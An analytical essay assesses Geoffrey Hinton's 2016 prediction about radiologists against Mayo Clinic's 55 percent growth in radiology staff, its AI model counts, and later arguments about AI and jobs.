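# Mayo Clinic's growing radiology staff as evidence against Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction about radiologists

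## What Hinton said about radiologists in 2016, and what he has said since

Geoffrey Hinton is a computer scientist and emeritus professor at the University of Toronto. His work on neural networks underlies much of today's AI and earned him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. In October 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the physicians who interpret medical images, because AI would soon outperform them. Radiology has been a standard test case for forecasts about AI and jobs ever since. Much of the argument now concerns the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital system based in Rochester, Minnesota. Lohr (2025) reported in the New York Times article *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* that Mayo's radiology staff had grown 55 percent since the forecast, while the hospital was using more than 250 AI models.

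Whether a growing staff counts against Hinton depends on what he forecast. Writers have quoted several versions of his forecast, some of which omit the longer of his two time limits.

### The job and the training

A radiologist reads X-rays, CT and MRI scans, mammograms and ultrasound images and reports what they show to the doctor who ordered them. Hinton was thinking of this part of the job, which is called image interpretation. Radiologists also advise surgeons, talk to patients, review medical records and supervise the staff who run the scanners. Some perform image-guided procedures, such as biopsies. Theodora Potretzke, a radiologist at Mayo, described the role to Lohr as "a doctor for other doctors".

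O*NET, a database of occupations sponsored by the US Department of Labor, lists 29 tasks for radiologists, and Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, judged that image-recognition software directly affects two of them. That count understates how much of the work is interpretation, because some tasks take far more time than others. It also treats writing the interpretive report as a separate task, though nobody can write one without reading the scan. Time is a better measure, and Joshua Gans, an economist at Toronto's Rotman School of Management, draws on an essay by Deena Mousa to put diagnosis at about a third of a radiologist's time.

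A second-year resident who wrote about Hinton's forecast in The New Republic in October 2024 describes the American training route as four years of medical school after college, a preliminary year of general medicine, four years of radiology residency, and one or two years of fellowship in a subspecialty. Someone who started medical school in autumn 2016 would therefore have finished residency in 2025 and a fellowship in 2026 or 2027. Someone who began the preliminary year in 2016 would have finished residency in 2021 and a fellowship in 2022 or 2023. The resident was a third-year college student when Hinton spoke and was still in training eight years later.

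### The words on the recording

The conference was Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence, at the Rotman School. It drew about 600 delegates, according to the University of Toronto's *2016 marks important turning point for artificial intelligence* (27 October 2016). The article also reports that Hinton, who then divided his time between the university and Google, went on stage to collect an award with two other pioneers of machine learning, Yoshua Bengio and Rich Sutton. It includes his guesses about new models of neurons and about training huge networks on small datasets, but does not mention radiologists. The remark became famous through a video from the Creative Destruction Lab, a start-up programme at Rotman.

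Hinton opens with "a few things that seem obvious", a phrase the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also quotes in a passage reproduced by Changelog's *What would it take for artificial intelligence to make real progress?* (2022). Hinton compares anyone who works as a radiologist to "the coyote that's already over the edge of the cliff" and still unaware of the drop, a reference to Wile E. Coyote of the Road Runner cartoons, who falls only when he notices there is nothing under him. He says, "People should stop training radiologists now." He calls it "just completely obvious" that within five years deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on many examples, will do better than radiologists, because it will get a lot more experience. He then hedges, in The New Republic's version of the line, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." He adds that he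 had said this at a hospital and that it had not gone down well.

Gans, who was in the room, remembers that Hinton sounded confident and remembers no pushback from the other two men on stage. He found the argument compelling at the time. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* notes that the video shows Sutton nodding.

Hinton also spoke to the physician and writer Siddhartha Mukherjee for an essay on AI and diagnosis in The New Yorker's issue of 3 April 2017, which Health Imaging's *AI think piece* recommended. The essay includes the ten-year qualification, which Hinton had already made on stage at the 2016 conference. Data Skeptic's *Are radiologists being replaced by AI?* quotes the coyote comparison, the advice and "it might be ten years" as one statement from that conference.

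Later versions vary, and most of the differences make the forecast look firmer. Lohr's quotation stops at five years. Robert Wachter, in *Premature Autopsy*, replaces the ten years with an ellipsis, so the line about having plenty of radiologists seems to follow directly from the five-year forecast. Fortune (2026) includes the ten years but gives them as a maximum, "10 at most", which is stronger than "might be". The trade site AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* says he predicted that AI would do everything radiologists can do within five years, which goes further than anything on the recording. Some writers, including Wachter and Agrawal's group, have "we should stop" instead of "people should stop", which doesn't change the meaning.

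The missing clause changes the forecast's deadline. Five years from the conference was October 2021 and ten years was October 2026, both of which have now passed. When Lohr's article came out in May 2025, a reader who knew only the short quotation would have thought the forecast was more than three years overdue, but under the full wording, Hinton's later date was still 17 months away.

### The performance claim and the training advice

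Gans splits the remark into a prediction and a prescription. The prediction, that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years or perhaps ten, fell within Hinton's expertise, while the prescription, his advice about training radiologists, largely did not.

Gans words the prediction more strongly than Hinton did, though, taking it to mean that AI will carry out the diagnostic task and remove the need for a human. Hinton said only that deep learning would "do better". Software can be better at a task for years before anyone lets it do the task alone, so a test of accuracy and a survey of who reads scans in hospitals could lead to different conclusions about the same forecast.

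The training advice follows from the performance claim only if several other things are true. Reading scans must make up nearly the whole job. Hospitals, regulators and insurers must let software read scans without a doctor soon after it becomes good enough. The number of scans must not grow so fast that it uses up the time saved. And there must be enough radiologists already at work to last until the software arrives, which is presumably why Hinton mentioned that there were plenty. This last condition is demanding, because if American hospitals had stopped taking trainees the day after the conference, existing trainees would have kept finishing residency until about 2021, and after that nobody would have replaced the radiologists who retired.

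Researchers could test the performance claim by giving the same scans to the software and to radiologists, then checking both against biopsy results or the patients' later histories. If radiologists were still ahead in October 2026, Hinton was wrong. But "do better than radiologists" can be read narrowly or broadly. A program that beats the average radiologist at finding lung nodules satisfies the narrow reading. The broad reading requires software that can find whatever is wrong in any scan, and Charles Kahn, a radiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Lohr in 2025 that the existing tools "for the most part look for one thing".

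Commenters were already disagreeing about this in 2023, in the forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*. One thought Hinton was mostly right on the technical side, since deep learning beat the average radiologist on many tasks, but completely wrong about the need to train people. Another proposed judging the prediction by whether deep learning could completely replace radiologists by November 2026, leaving aside legal requirements for a trained physician. This test is stricter than Hinton's original claim because it covers the whole job.

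Headcount is very weak evidence about the performance claim on either interpretation. A hospital could own software that reads scans better than any of its radiologists and still hire more of them if the law required a doctor's signature or the number of scans doubled.

Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists should be judged separately. It was wrong if hospitals turned out to need the people it would have kept out of the field. Those people would have started work from about 2021 on, so the evidence should come from those years. Unfilled posts, rising pay and growing departments all count against the advice, and Mayo's hiring is evidence of this kind.

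Some students seem to have listened to Hinton. Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, reports that graduates of US medical schools filled only 41 percent of American radiology residency places in 2020, and he blames the fear of AI. By 2024 the number of US students choosing diagnostic radiology had nearly doubled. The New Republic's resident knows at least a few people who picked other careers because of such predictions. If the forecast put off enough trainees, it may have caused a little of the shortage that people now cite against it. The effect was probably small, since graduates of foreign schools can take places that Americans leave, and anyone deterred in 2020 would not have finished residency before 2024.

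Wachter also thinks the warning may prove right over several decades. That is possible, and someone who began medical school in 2016 could still be working in the 2050s. But Hinton said to stop training radiologists "now", and training for a career that provides twenty or thirty good years is not a mistake.

### What Hinton has taken back

Hinton has revised the forecast several times. According to The New Republic, he said in 2023 that deep learning would match radiologists in another 10 or 15 years, which means 2033 to 2038.

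In May 2025, Hinton answered Lohr by email. He wrote that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, that he had not made clear he meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected that within a few years "a combination of A.I. and a radiologist" would do most image interpretation, and that radiologists would become much more efficient as well as more accurate.

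Two months later, on 9 July, the journalist Nicholas Thompson raised the subject with Hinton at the AI for Good summit, in a conversation transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). Thompson described the prediction as saying that radiologists would mostly be out of work in five years. Hinton objected that he had been talking only about interpreting images, not the rest of the job. He said he had expected AI to interpret most images within about five years "with radiologists just checking up on them". He said he had been wrong "by about a factor of three", partly because he underestimated how conservative the medical profession is. Thompson calculated that this would mean 2031. Hinton would not commit to that year, saying that after getting the date so wrong once, he would be foolish to claim exactly a factor of three.

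The restriction to image analysis fits only one of the sentences on the recording, the one about deep learning doing better. The coyote comparison is about people who work as radiologists, not one of their tasks. The advice to stop training radiologists doesn't fit either, because nobody can stop training people in image interpretation while still training them for the rest of radiology. That advice would have made no sense if Hinton had had the rest of the job in mind.

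His fullest account is also the most candid on this point. In Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), an interview from June 2026, he called the forecast a bad prediction and said he had not known enough about what radiologists do. His model had been a former student with a medical degree, who did a physics doctorate with him, did not particularly like people, and took a job where he interpreted scans and never talked to anyone. So in 2016 Hinton apparently believed that reading scans was more or less the whole job, which is what the advice required. (He also remembered the remark as "just a lecture at a hospital" and not a public statement. He most likely had in mind the earlier talk that he mentions on the conference video.)

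His other reason was new. He said health care is elastic, meaning that people use a lot more of it when it becomes cheaper or easier to get. The radiologist's reading makes up a significant part of a scan's cost. As AI speeds up the reading, the cost falls and doctors order more scans, so the time saved on each one does not lead to fewer radiologists. Agrawal and colleagues had already written in 2019 that faster reading lowers the demand for radiologists if the number of scans is fixed, but that the number could rise enough to cancel the effect.

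This argument is weaker than Hinton made it sound, at least if it relies on lower prices to increase the number of scans. Suppose AI cuts the radiologist's time per scan by 10 percent. The need for radiologists then stays level only if the number of scans rises by about 11 percent. If the radiologist accounts for a quarter of the cost of a scan (a figure chosen only for illustration), the saving lowers the price by 2.5 percent, and it is hard to believe that such a small discount would lead to 11 percent more scans. The argument is much stronger where patients are waiting because no radiologist is free, since faster reading there leads to more scans regardless of price.

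Hinton has not changed the direction of his forecast. He told Big Technology that he had been "way early", but that AI would eventually read nearly all scans. Radiologists would consult on a few tricky ones and continue their other work, such as discussing treatment with patients. When the interviewer asked whether there would then be more radiologists or fewer, Hinton said he didn't know for sure.

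## The New York Times report from Mayo Clinic and its figures

Lohr reported from Mayo's main campus in Rochester, and The New York Times published his article on 14 May 2025. The print edition carried it five days later under the headline "A.I. Gives Help, Not Pink Slips, To Radiologists". He interviewed three Mayo radiologists: Matthew Callstrom, who chaired the department; Theodora Potretzke, who specialises in the kidneys, bladder and reproductive organs; and Francis Baffour. He also spoke to John Halamka, who oversees Mayo's digital projects. He quoted three people from outside Mayo: Kahn, Hinton and David Autor, a labour economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Autor thinks that people who predict job losses from AI often underestimate how complex the jobs are.

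According to Callstrom, Hinton's warning and advances in image recognition prompted the radiology department's leaders to set up a group in 2016 to assess what AI might do to their work. They did not expect AI to replace radiologists ("We knew how hard it is and all that is involved," Callstrom said), but they decided to invest in it. By 2025 the department had an AI team of 40, including AI scientists, radiology researchers, data analysts and software engineers.

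Baffour told Lohr that AI was "everywhere in our workflow now", often in the background. Makers of CT and MRI scanners use it to speed up imaging and clean up the images. One program picks out the images most likely to show an abnormal growth, so the radiologist looks at those first. Another checks for blood clots in the heart or lungs, even when the doctor ordered the scan for a different reason. Lohr concluded that AI was so far making doctors more efficient and extending their abilities without taking anyone's job.

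Most of Lohr's Mayo sources had a stake in the technology. Callstrom and Halamka lead AI work there, and Potretzke helped develop the tool she showed him. That is no reason to doubt their accounts of software they use every day, but he quotes nobody at Mayo who tried a tool and gave up on it.

### The kidney tool

Lohr's most detailed example is a program that measures kidney volume. Potretzke used to do this largely by hand, with an on-screen ruler and some guesswork. This was slow and the results varied. Now she opens the image, clicks an icon and gets the volume at once, which saves her 15 to 30 minutes each time she examines a kidney image. She helped design the program, which marks different tissues in different colours, and checked its measurements.

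Kidney volume matters most in polycystic kidney disease, an inherited condition in which growing cysts enlarge the kidneys. *Size Matters* (Prince, Weiss and Blumenfeld, 2023) explains that creatinine, a standard blood marker of kidney function, often stays normal until relatively late in the disease, whereas total kidney volume tracks its progress earlier. Doctors use height-adjusted volume and age to assign patients to one of five classes that predict when they will need dialysis or a transplant. Some doctors also use the classes to decide who is eligible for the drug tolvaptan, so a bad measurement could change a patient's treatment.

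So Potretzke has handed over an important task, but she still judges what the scan means. She told Lohr she was "not in a place where I give up interpretive conclusions". For instance, the five classes apply only to patients with cysts spread evenly through both kidneys, and somebody has to check that the patient is one of them.

Measuring and interpreting overlap, because measuring an organ is part of stating what a scan shows. The software measures organs faster and more consistently than a specialist did by hand, so Hinton's claim about performance looks right for this one task. Potretzke still has a job because measuring was a small part of the work.

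Lohr does not report how many of Mayo's examinations call for a kidney volume, so the total time saved can't be calculated from the 15 to 30 minutes saved on each. A tool that saves seconds on a very common scan might matter more. Micky Tripathi, who became Mayo's chief AI implementation officer two days before Lohr's article appeared, described one on the Nemours Children's Health podcast *Exploring Mayo Clinic's AI Evolution with Micky Tripathi, PhD, MPP*. Mayo was starting to introduce a model for chest X-rays that seemed, on early evidence, to save 30 to 45 seconds per film. Some radiologists have 125 of these films waiting when they arrive in the morning. The model would save 62 to 94 minutes on that many films, about as much as the kidney tool saves over two to six examinations.

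The chest X-ray work is also closer to what Hinton had in mind. In an essay for the Milken Institute, *Transforming Health Care Through Technological Shifts*, Mayo describes a model, built with Microsoft and trained on 1.5 million chest X-rays, that identifies acute disease and checks the position of tubes and lines. In August 2026, Mayo and Microsoft were still exploring uses that included preliminary reports, according to ICT&Health's *Inside Mayo Clinic's 150 AI models* (2026). If that works, the software will draft the interpretation and the radiologist will check it. That would be one form of the combination of AI and radiologist that Hinton, in his email to Lohr, expected within a few years.

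### More than 400 radiologists

Lohr wrote that the radiology staff had grown 55 percent, to more than 400, since Hinton's forecast. He gave no number for 2016, but dividing 400 by 1.55 gives about 258. Mayo would then have added about 142 radiologists in eight and a half years, or roughly 5 percent a year.

The figure of 258 is hard to check against Mayo's public documents. The annual report for 2016, Mayo Clinic (2017), counts 4,590 physicians and scientists but gives no separate figure for radiologists. The recent number is easier to check because Mayo Clinic's *Advanced imaging for complex conditions*, a web page dated February 2026, lists "nearly 400 radiologists and 30 physicists" across the campuses in Minnesota, Arizona and Florida and the Mayo Clinic Health System, a network of community hospitals and clinics in the Midwest.

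The web page's "nearly 400" is slightly lower than Lohr's "more than 400". Lohr's figure may have included the physicists, a few radiologists may have left, or the page may be out of date. The difference matters little. If Mayo had 258 radiologists in 2016 and has 390 now, the number has grown by 51 percent.

More importantly, the figure covers the whole Mayo system. Mayo Clinic says its Rochester department has more than 180 radiologists and physicists, so probably fewer than half of the 400 work on the campus Lohr visited. He does not say where the growth took place or whether any of it came from Mayo absorbing existing practices, which would raise Mayo's headcount without adding to the country's supply of radiologists. There is no sign that it did, but a percentage alone can't rule it out.

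Mayo's total staff also grew by 32 percent, from 63,078 at the end of 2016 to the nearly 83,000 that Mayo Clinic reported for 2024. However, the two totals may not count the same people. The 2016 total excludes residents, fellows and students, while the 2022 total of 76,000 includes 2,500 clinical residents and research fellows (Mayo Clinic, 2023). Mayo didn't specify in its announcement for 2024 whether that year's total includes trainees. If it includes about as many as the 2022 total, the growth was closer to 28 percent.

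Radiology grew faster than that on either count. If the number of radiologists had only kept pace with Mayo's total staff, it would have reached 330 to 340 by 2025. Roughly half of the 142 extra radiologists are therefore what one would expect from Mayo's overall growth.

Other doctors are a better comparison, and the definitions seem to match. Mayo had 4,590 physicians and scientists at the end of 2016 and 5,500 at the end of 2022, not counting trainees in either year. That is a 20 percent increase in six years, or about 3 percent a year, compared with roughly 5 percent a year for radiologists. Mayo took up AI early and still expanded radiology faster than its medical staff in general. This makes the training advice harder to defend, and it is stronger evidence than the 55 percent figure alone, which partly reflects the growth of the whole organisation.

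Workload is one likely reason for the hiring. Applied Radiology's *The radiologist's gerbil wheel* describes a study that Mayo researchers published in July 2015, more than a year before Hinton spoke. They calculated that radiologists had to review one CT or MRI image every three to four seconds, throughout an eight-hour day, to keep up with demand. That workload is a reason to hire radiologists regardless of expectations about AI. Christopher Snowbeck of The Minnesota Star Tribune reported double-digit growth in visits to Mayo's hospitals and outpatient centres between 2022 and 2024, although staff shortages had held Mayo back in 2022.

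### More than 250 AI models

Lohr's other figure, more than 250 AI models, covers all of Mayo, not just its 400 radiologists. He says the radiology and cardiology departments use the most, but gives no number for either. Many of the models do not involve scans. Some look for heart disease in electrocardiograms (ECGs), and others take notes during appointments or sort the records that patients bring from elsewhere.

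Other counts of Mayo's models range from 40 to more than 500. The trade publication Becker's Hospital Review published both the lowest and the highest, in *Mayo Clinic created 160+ AI algorithms* and *5 lessons from Mayo Clinic's more than 500 AI models*. It also published a count from the summer of Lohr's article, in *6 things to know about Mayo Clinic's 97 AI algorithms*. Colin Fly gave another count in *Seeing the Unseen*, in Mayo's magazine. Clare Duffy's CNN article, *One of the world's most prominent hospitals...*, gives a count from Callstrom.

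| Date | Source | Models | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Becker's Hospital Review | 40 | Deployed in patient care, out of more than 160 that Mayo had created |
| May 2025 | Lohr | More than 250 | In use, whether developed at Mayo or licensed |
| June 2025 | Fly | More than 60 | Deployed and running automatically |
| July 2025 | Becker's Hospital Review | 97 | In use, with another 270 in development |
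| Undated | Milken Institute | Over 300 | Available to staff; more than 90 are machine learning models |
| August 2026 | Duffy | Around 150 | Deployed |
| August 2026 | Becker's Hospital Review | More than 500 | In various stages of deployment |

Lohr's count of 250 models in May 2025 included licensed ones, while the count of 97 in July seems to cover only models that Mayo developed itself. In a podcast interview, Tripathi gave the same numbers as the July count, 97 in daily use and more than 270 on the way, and added that "those are just the internally developed ones". That excludes the AI features in Epic, the software that holds Mayo's patient records, and products from outside companies such as Abridge and Ambience. The two counts are consistent if Mayo was licensing about 150 models in May.

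The Milken Institute essay fits this explanation fairly well. Its count of more than 90 machine learning models is close to Tripathi's 97. The remaining 200 or so could be licensed products or simpler programs that do not learn from data.

Someone at Mayo might instead have given Lohr a number that included unfinished work, since the 250 is close to the 270 models Mayo had in development that summer. No source shows that this happened, and Lohr's description of models in use, some of them licensed, fits the first explanation better. Outsiders can't settle the matter because Mayo publishes no complete list. Even the later figure of 150 is uncertain. Duffy reports it as the number deployed, while ICT&Health, citing her interview, treats it as a portfolio that includes models still in development or validation.

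Most of the growth in Mayo's radiology staff probably came before most of its AI, so the 55 percent increase is a poor test of what happens to hiring once AI is in wide use. Mayo had 40 of its own models in use with patients in July 2023, 97 two years later and around 150 by August 2026 (if that last count also covers only its own). The 40 models were spread across every specialty, though the count leaves out licensed tools. If the radiology staff grew at a steady rate from 2016, Mayo had already added about 100 of the 142 extra radiologists by July 2023.

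The number of models also doesn't measure how much Mayo uses them, and one model in routine use could easily matter more than dozens that doctors seldom open. Callstrom told Duffy that Mayo's doctors can try a new tool and ignore it if they don't like it, and that the adoption rate is the best measure of success. By contrast, a model that detects one form of heart failure runs on every Mayo patient who has an ECG, according to Fly.

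### What hiring would have been without AI

Mayo's experience shows that a hospital can use AI extensively while hiring more radiologists, so it disproves the expectation that every hospital with good AI would be cutting radiologists by 2025. But AI's effect on hiring is the difference between the number of radiologists Mayo has and the number it would have had without AI, and nobody has measured the second number.

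A rough calculation shows why Mayo's headcount alone can't tell us whether AI has saved radiologists time. The number of radiologists a hospital needs depends on how many scans it does, how long each one takes to read, and how many hours each radiologist spends reading. If those hours have stayed the same, Mayo's 55 percent growth in radiologists could mean 55 percent more scans with no time saved, 72 percent more with AI cutting the time for each by 10 percent, or 94 percent more with a cut of 20 percent. In the last case, Mayo would have needed about 500 radiologists without AI instead of 400.

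Examination counts for 2016 and 2025 would narrow this down. Mayo Clinic says its Rochester radiology department performs more than 1 million examinations a year, but its 2016 annual report gives only the number of patients, 1,318,800.

AI may also have added to the hiring. Faster reading lets a hospital accept more patients, and building AI tools takes up radiologists' time. Potretzke, for example, was not reading scans while she designed and tested the kidney program. A hospital that only bought its software would need less of its radiologists' time for this work.

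Thomas Davenport, who studies business technology at Babson College, said in The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Inside Mayo Clinic's push to become health care's AI powerhouse* (2025) that Mayo's AI projects were probably broader than those of any other health care institution he knew. If AI were already destroying radiologists' jobs, Mayo would be a sensible place to look for the losses. But Mayo also has the money and patients to keep expanding, so it could use any time saved to do more work, whereas a poorer hospital might leave posts unfilled.

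In August 2025, three months after Lohr's article, Callstrom told the Star Tribune that he expected AI to cause no job losses at Mayo, but that greater efficiency might eventually lower "the rate of growth of staff" in parts of the organisation. A year later he told Duffy that jobs were changing but, so far, not going away.

Slower growth of this kind would be easy to miss. If Mayo's 2025 staff of 400 radiologists kept growing by 5 percent a year, it would reach about 620 in 2034. If AI cut the growth rate to 2 percent, it would reach about 478. A reporter visiting Rochester in 2034 could then truthfully write that the staff had grown by a fifth since 2025, even though it had about 140 fewer radiologists than it would have had without AI.

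## How the Mayo figures were cited and altered

The Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted Lohr's article two days after it was published, as *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025), and trade publications condensed it to a few paragraphs each. The short versions generally kept the 55 percent growth in radiologists and the 250 AI models, but were less precise about what the two figures covered.

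### Errors in the first retellings

The 400 radiologists Lohr mentioned work across the whole Mayo system. Stempniak's article for the trade site Radiology Business, *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*, placed them at "the Mayo Clinic in Rochester, Minnesota", where probably fewer than half of them work. The mistake is easy to make because Lohr reported from Rochester and never said that the number included other states.

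Stempniak also credited the Times with a forecast that the supply of radiologists would grow by 26 percent in 30 years. Lohr had mentioned the American College of Radiology study behind the forecast but gave no percentage. In November 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton Could Perhaps Be Right About AI… but Wrong About Radiologists* (Dans, 2026) said that demand for radiologists had risen by 26 percent in the ten years since Hinton's prediction. Dans may have used another source. If not, the article misreported a projected increase in supply by 2055 as a past increase in demand.

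Coverage of the 250 models was less accurate. Becker's Hospital Review's *Mayo Clinic radiology leads in AI use* correctly places them "across its footprint", meaning all of Mayo. The Decoder placed them all in the radiology department and added that cardiology used many of them too. Mayo Clinic Platform, the Mayo division that Halamka heads, also got this wrong on its website. Its one-sentence summary of the Becker's item, also titled *Mayo Clinic radiology leads in AI use*, credits the department with "hundreds of AI models". The error strengthens the case against Hinton by making radiology at Mayo look far more automated than Lohr's article showed.

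Two of the retellings included Hinton's emailed reply. Stempniak reported it almost in full, after calling the prediction "far from prescient". Hinton had written that he spoke too broadly in 2016, but The Decoder reported him as admitting that he "focused too narrowly on image analysis". This turned an admission about his wording into one about his understanding of the job, which he did not make until his interview with Big Technology a year later. The Decoder also put his forecast that AI will make radiologists more efficient in the present tense, as if it had already come true. It called the 2016 prediction "wildly overconfident" and said that following his advice could have had severe consequences for patients.

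Becker's did not mention Hinton, only "fears that AI would replace radiologists". Mayo Clinic Platform's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* likewise mentions "early predictions" of replacement without saying whose they were, and says AI is "enhancing, not eliminating, radiology jobs". Leaving out Hinton also leaves out his deadline and his reply. Another Mayo Clinic Platform summary, *Radiologists aren't going anywhere*, repeats Halamka's own forecast that within five years it will be malpractice not to use AI. The summary does not comment on this second five-year forecast, which comes due in 2030.

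Halamka was more careful in *Is AI Threatening Physicians' Livelihood?*, a column he wrote with Cerrato for the same site. They quote Hinton by name, but give only his five-year limit, and say that his prediction "has yet to come true". They do not use Mayo's staffing as evidence.

None of these retellings claims that AI caused the hiring. The Decoder wrote that the number of radiologists had grown "despite the rise of AI tools", which implies that AI was expected to reduce it.

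### Radiology as a general example

By 2026 people were citing radiologists without mentioning Mayo. GRASP Lab's *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026), a copy of a CNN article, notes that technology executives mentioned radiologists several times at the World Economic Forum in Davos that January. Bolt's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), published on the conservative site Townhall, used the story to argue that AI raises productivity without eliminating jobs.

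*A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), published in Fortune in May 2026, takes Hinton's reply from the Times but omits the Mayo figures and relies on national numbers. It cites Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, who had said on a podcast that AI had not wiped out radiologists: "Maybe it will eventually, but not in the last five years." It also cites Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang, who had said that pessimists confuse reading scans with a radiologist's whole job.

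Huang, who sells the hardware that most AI runs on, has told the story often. Healthcare Economist's *With AI, why do we still have radiologists?* (2026) quotes him saying that computer vision became superhuman in 2019 or 2020 "and yet the number of radiologists grew". In OncoDaily's *Jensen Huang Delivers a Powerful, Hopeful Answer to Gloomy AI Job Forecasts*, he adds a causal claim that the Mayo retellings do not make. He argues that faster reading lets radiologists handle more scans, which brings in more patients, and "when they have better economics, they hire more radiologists".

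The White House Council of Economic Advisers puts forward a similar idea more cautiously. Its *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) suggests that radiology may be a case of Jevons' paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently raises total use of it. The Council says AI can increase employment this way only if it makes workers meaningfully more productive, the savings lower prices, and the lower prices raise demand by more than the labour saved. It does not check whether radiology meets any of these conditions and points only to high employment. Employment would also be high if an ageing population needed more scans, so neither Huang nor the Council has shown that AI is the cause.

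In a November 2026 Fortune commentary, *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, Jones (2026) and Patrick O'Donnell begin with Hinton's advice but argue for training more people in a different occupation, radiologic technologists, who operate the scanners. Both men run training programmes in the San Francisco Bay Area, which has about 2,920 technologists, roughly 600 fewer than they would expect for a labour market of its size. The shortfall may be a good reason to train more technologists, but it is not evidence about Hinton's forecast for radiologists. Software that reads a finished scan does not position the patient or run the machine, so if AI made reading cheaper and doctors ordered more scans, hospitals would need more technologists even while they cut radiologists.

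### A job is more than one of its tasks

Autor told Lohr that jobs are complex, and supported the point by saying that "radiologists do a lot more than reading scans". According to TechRadar's *You have to separate the task from the purpose of the job*, Huang said at a 2026 conference that, as a general rule, AI puts tasks at risk but not the jobs they belong to. He said the purpose of a radiologist's job is to diagnose disease.

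How much this protects radiologists depends on how much of their time they spend reading images. The usual figure of about a third comes from Deena Mousa's Works in Progress essay, *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, which cites a 2012 study of staff radiologists in three hospitals who spent 36 percent of their time interpreting images. A reader objected in the comments that the total included meals and personal time, and that much of the rest was teaching and image-guided procedures, which not all radiologists do. The reader thought interpretation could well take up most of a typical radiologist's working time.

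Even the lower figure leaves room for large job losses. If software took over all the interpretation in a department of 100 radiologists, 64 could do the remaining work. To keep all 100 busy, that work would have to grow by 56 percent. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that doctors would spend more time on their other tasks, but someone would have to want that extra work and pay for it. Autor's point is therefore a good reason to doubt that the occupation will disappear, but it doesn't fully support Huang's rule, because it gives little reason to expect the occupation to stay the same size.

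Herpfer also attached the condition that AI must not become able to do everything a person can. This is a large concession, because Lohr wrote his article partly in response to AI companies whose leaders expect their systems to surpass people at most cognitive tasks within a few years. Under Herpfer's condition, radiology is no reason for reassurance about such systems.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, suggests that the theory of jobs as bundles of tasks may be incomplete. In a comment reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, he says that as far as he can tell, no one has identified a task at which radiologists beat AI, yet their numbers are growing. A simpler explanation is that one of the tasks is to find whatever is wrong in a scan without knowing in advance what to look for. Wachter describes a demonstration in which software found a fracture in one forearm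 bone but missed another an inch away in the neighbouring bone, because its makers had not trained it on that bone.

### The canary in the coal mine

Gans compares radiologists to the canaries that miners took underground because poisonous gas would kill the birds first. A living canary meant that the air was safe, though a dead one might have died of something else. Radiologists were the workers AI seemed most likely to displace, and they are thriving, which Gans thinks "should give us more confidence that AI will not displace humans". He adds that the signal is not perfect.

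Radiologists' jobs are evidence about other jobs only if radiologists have had the same exposure to AI as other workers. In the same essay, Gans concedes that AI diagnosis has "a very small footprint". Mousa writes that stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60 percent of the models but only a minority of American scans, and that by one 2024 estimate just 48 percent of radiologists used AI.

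By a rough estimate, such use could have only a small effect on staffing. If AI fully took over a tenth of a department's image reading, which takes up 36 percent of working time, it would save 3.6 percent of the department's hours, or fewer than four posts in 100. Even that assumption is generous, because a radiologist usually still checks the result. Mayo's radiology staff grew by 3.6 percent about every nine months. Its headcount is therefore weak evidence about whether software that could read every scan would cost radiologists their jobs.

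Gans could answer that nine years after Hinton called the outcome obvious, AI had taken over little of the work that seemed easiest to automate, and that this should lower confidence in very fast timetables for other jobs. That is a fair point about speed, but it is weak evidence about what happens once the software can do the work. If Huang is right that AI already reads scans better than people, then radiologists' continued employment is much stronger evidence that jobs can survive capable AI, unless something other than their usefulness is protecting them.

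### Legal protection

West (2025), in *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*, argues that the law is protecting radiologists. He objects to Lohr's description of radiology as "a telling case study". He checked ten AI radiology products, which he had a chatbot pick at random, and found that patients could not legally use any of them in place of a radiologist. Only one had a billing code, and providers could charge for it only in combination with human work. West adds that malpractice insurers do not cover AI that reads scans alone. Few other workers have customers who are legally barred from replacing them, so he thinks radiology is weak evidence about jobs in general. He also considers Hinton's statement an offhand remark, so its failure is a weak argument against more careful forecasts.

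Ten products is a small sample, and "prohibited" is a little too strong, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can clear software that works without a doctor, though the standard is much higher. It has cleared IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. Its maker compensates clinics that follow the rules for its use if the software makes an error.

A commenter on West's post raised a better objection, that the law may require a doctor because the software does not yet work well enough. In that case the legal barrier is partly a sign of AI's limits, and radiology is some evidence of how hard automation is. West replied that regulations often have little to do with a product's safety, and gave the example of glasses, which American shops cannot sell without an eye examination. Both explanations are probably right to some extent, and staffing figures cannot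 separate them.

Content moderation on social media shows how far automation can go when no licensed profession limits it. According to Works in Progress, machines make 94 percent of moderation decisions on Facebook and 98 percent on Instagram. Mousa still thinks many skilled jobs are more like radiology.

Legal protection may not last, either. A Canadian radiologist argues in Delve's *For AI to reshape radiology, policymakers need to act* that once software is more accurate than people, having a person read every image becomes "a million-dollar line-item begging for deletion". The writer worries that badly managed automation will drive out radiologists whom hospitals still need for complex cases.

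### The claim that staffing leaves open

Using Gans's split between prediction and prescription, one could argue in Hinton's defence that hospitals' hiring refutes his advice about training radiologists but doesn't test his claim about AI's performance. That defence is sound as far as it goes, but it also means that Hinton's supporters could not have cited shrinking departments as proof of the performance claim.

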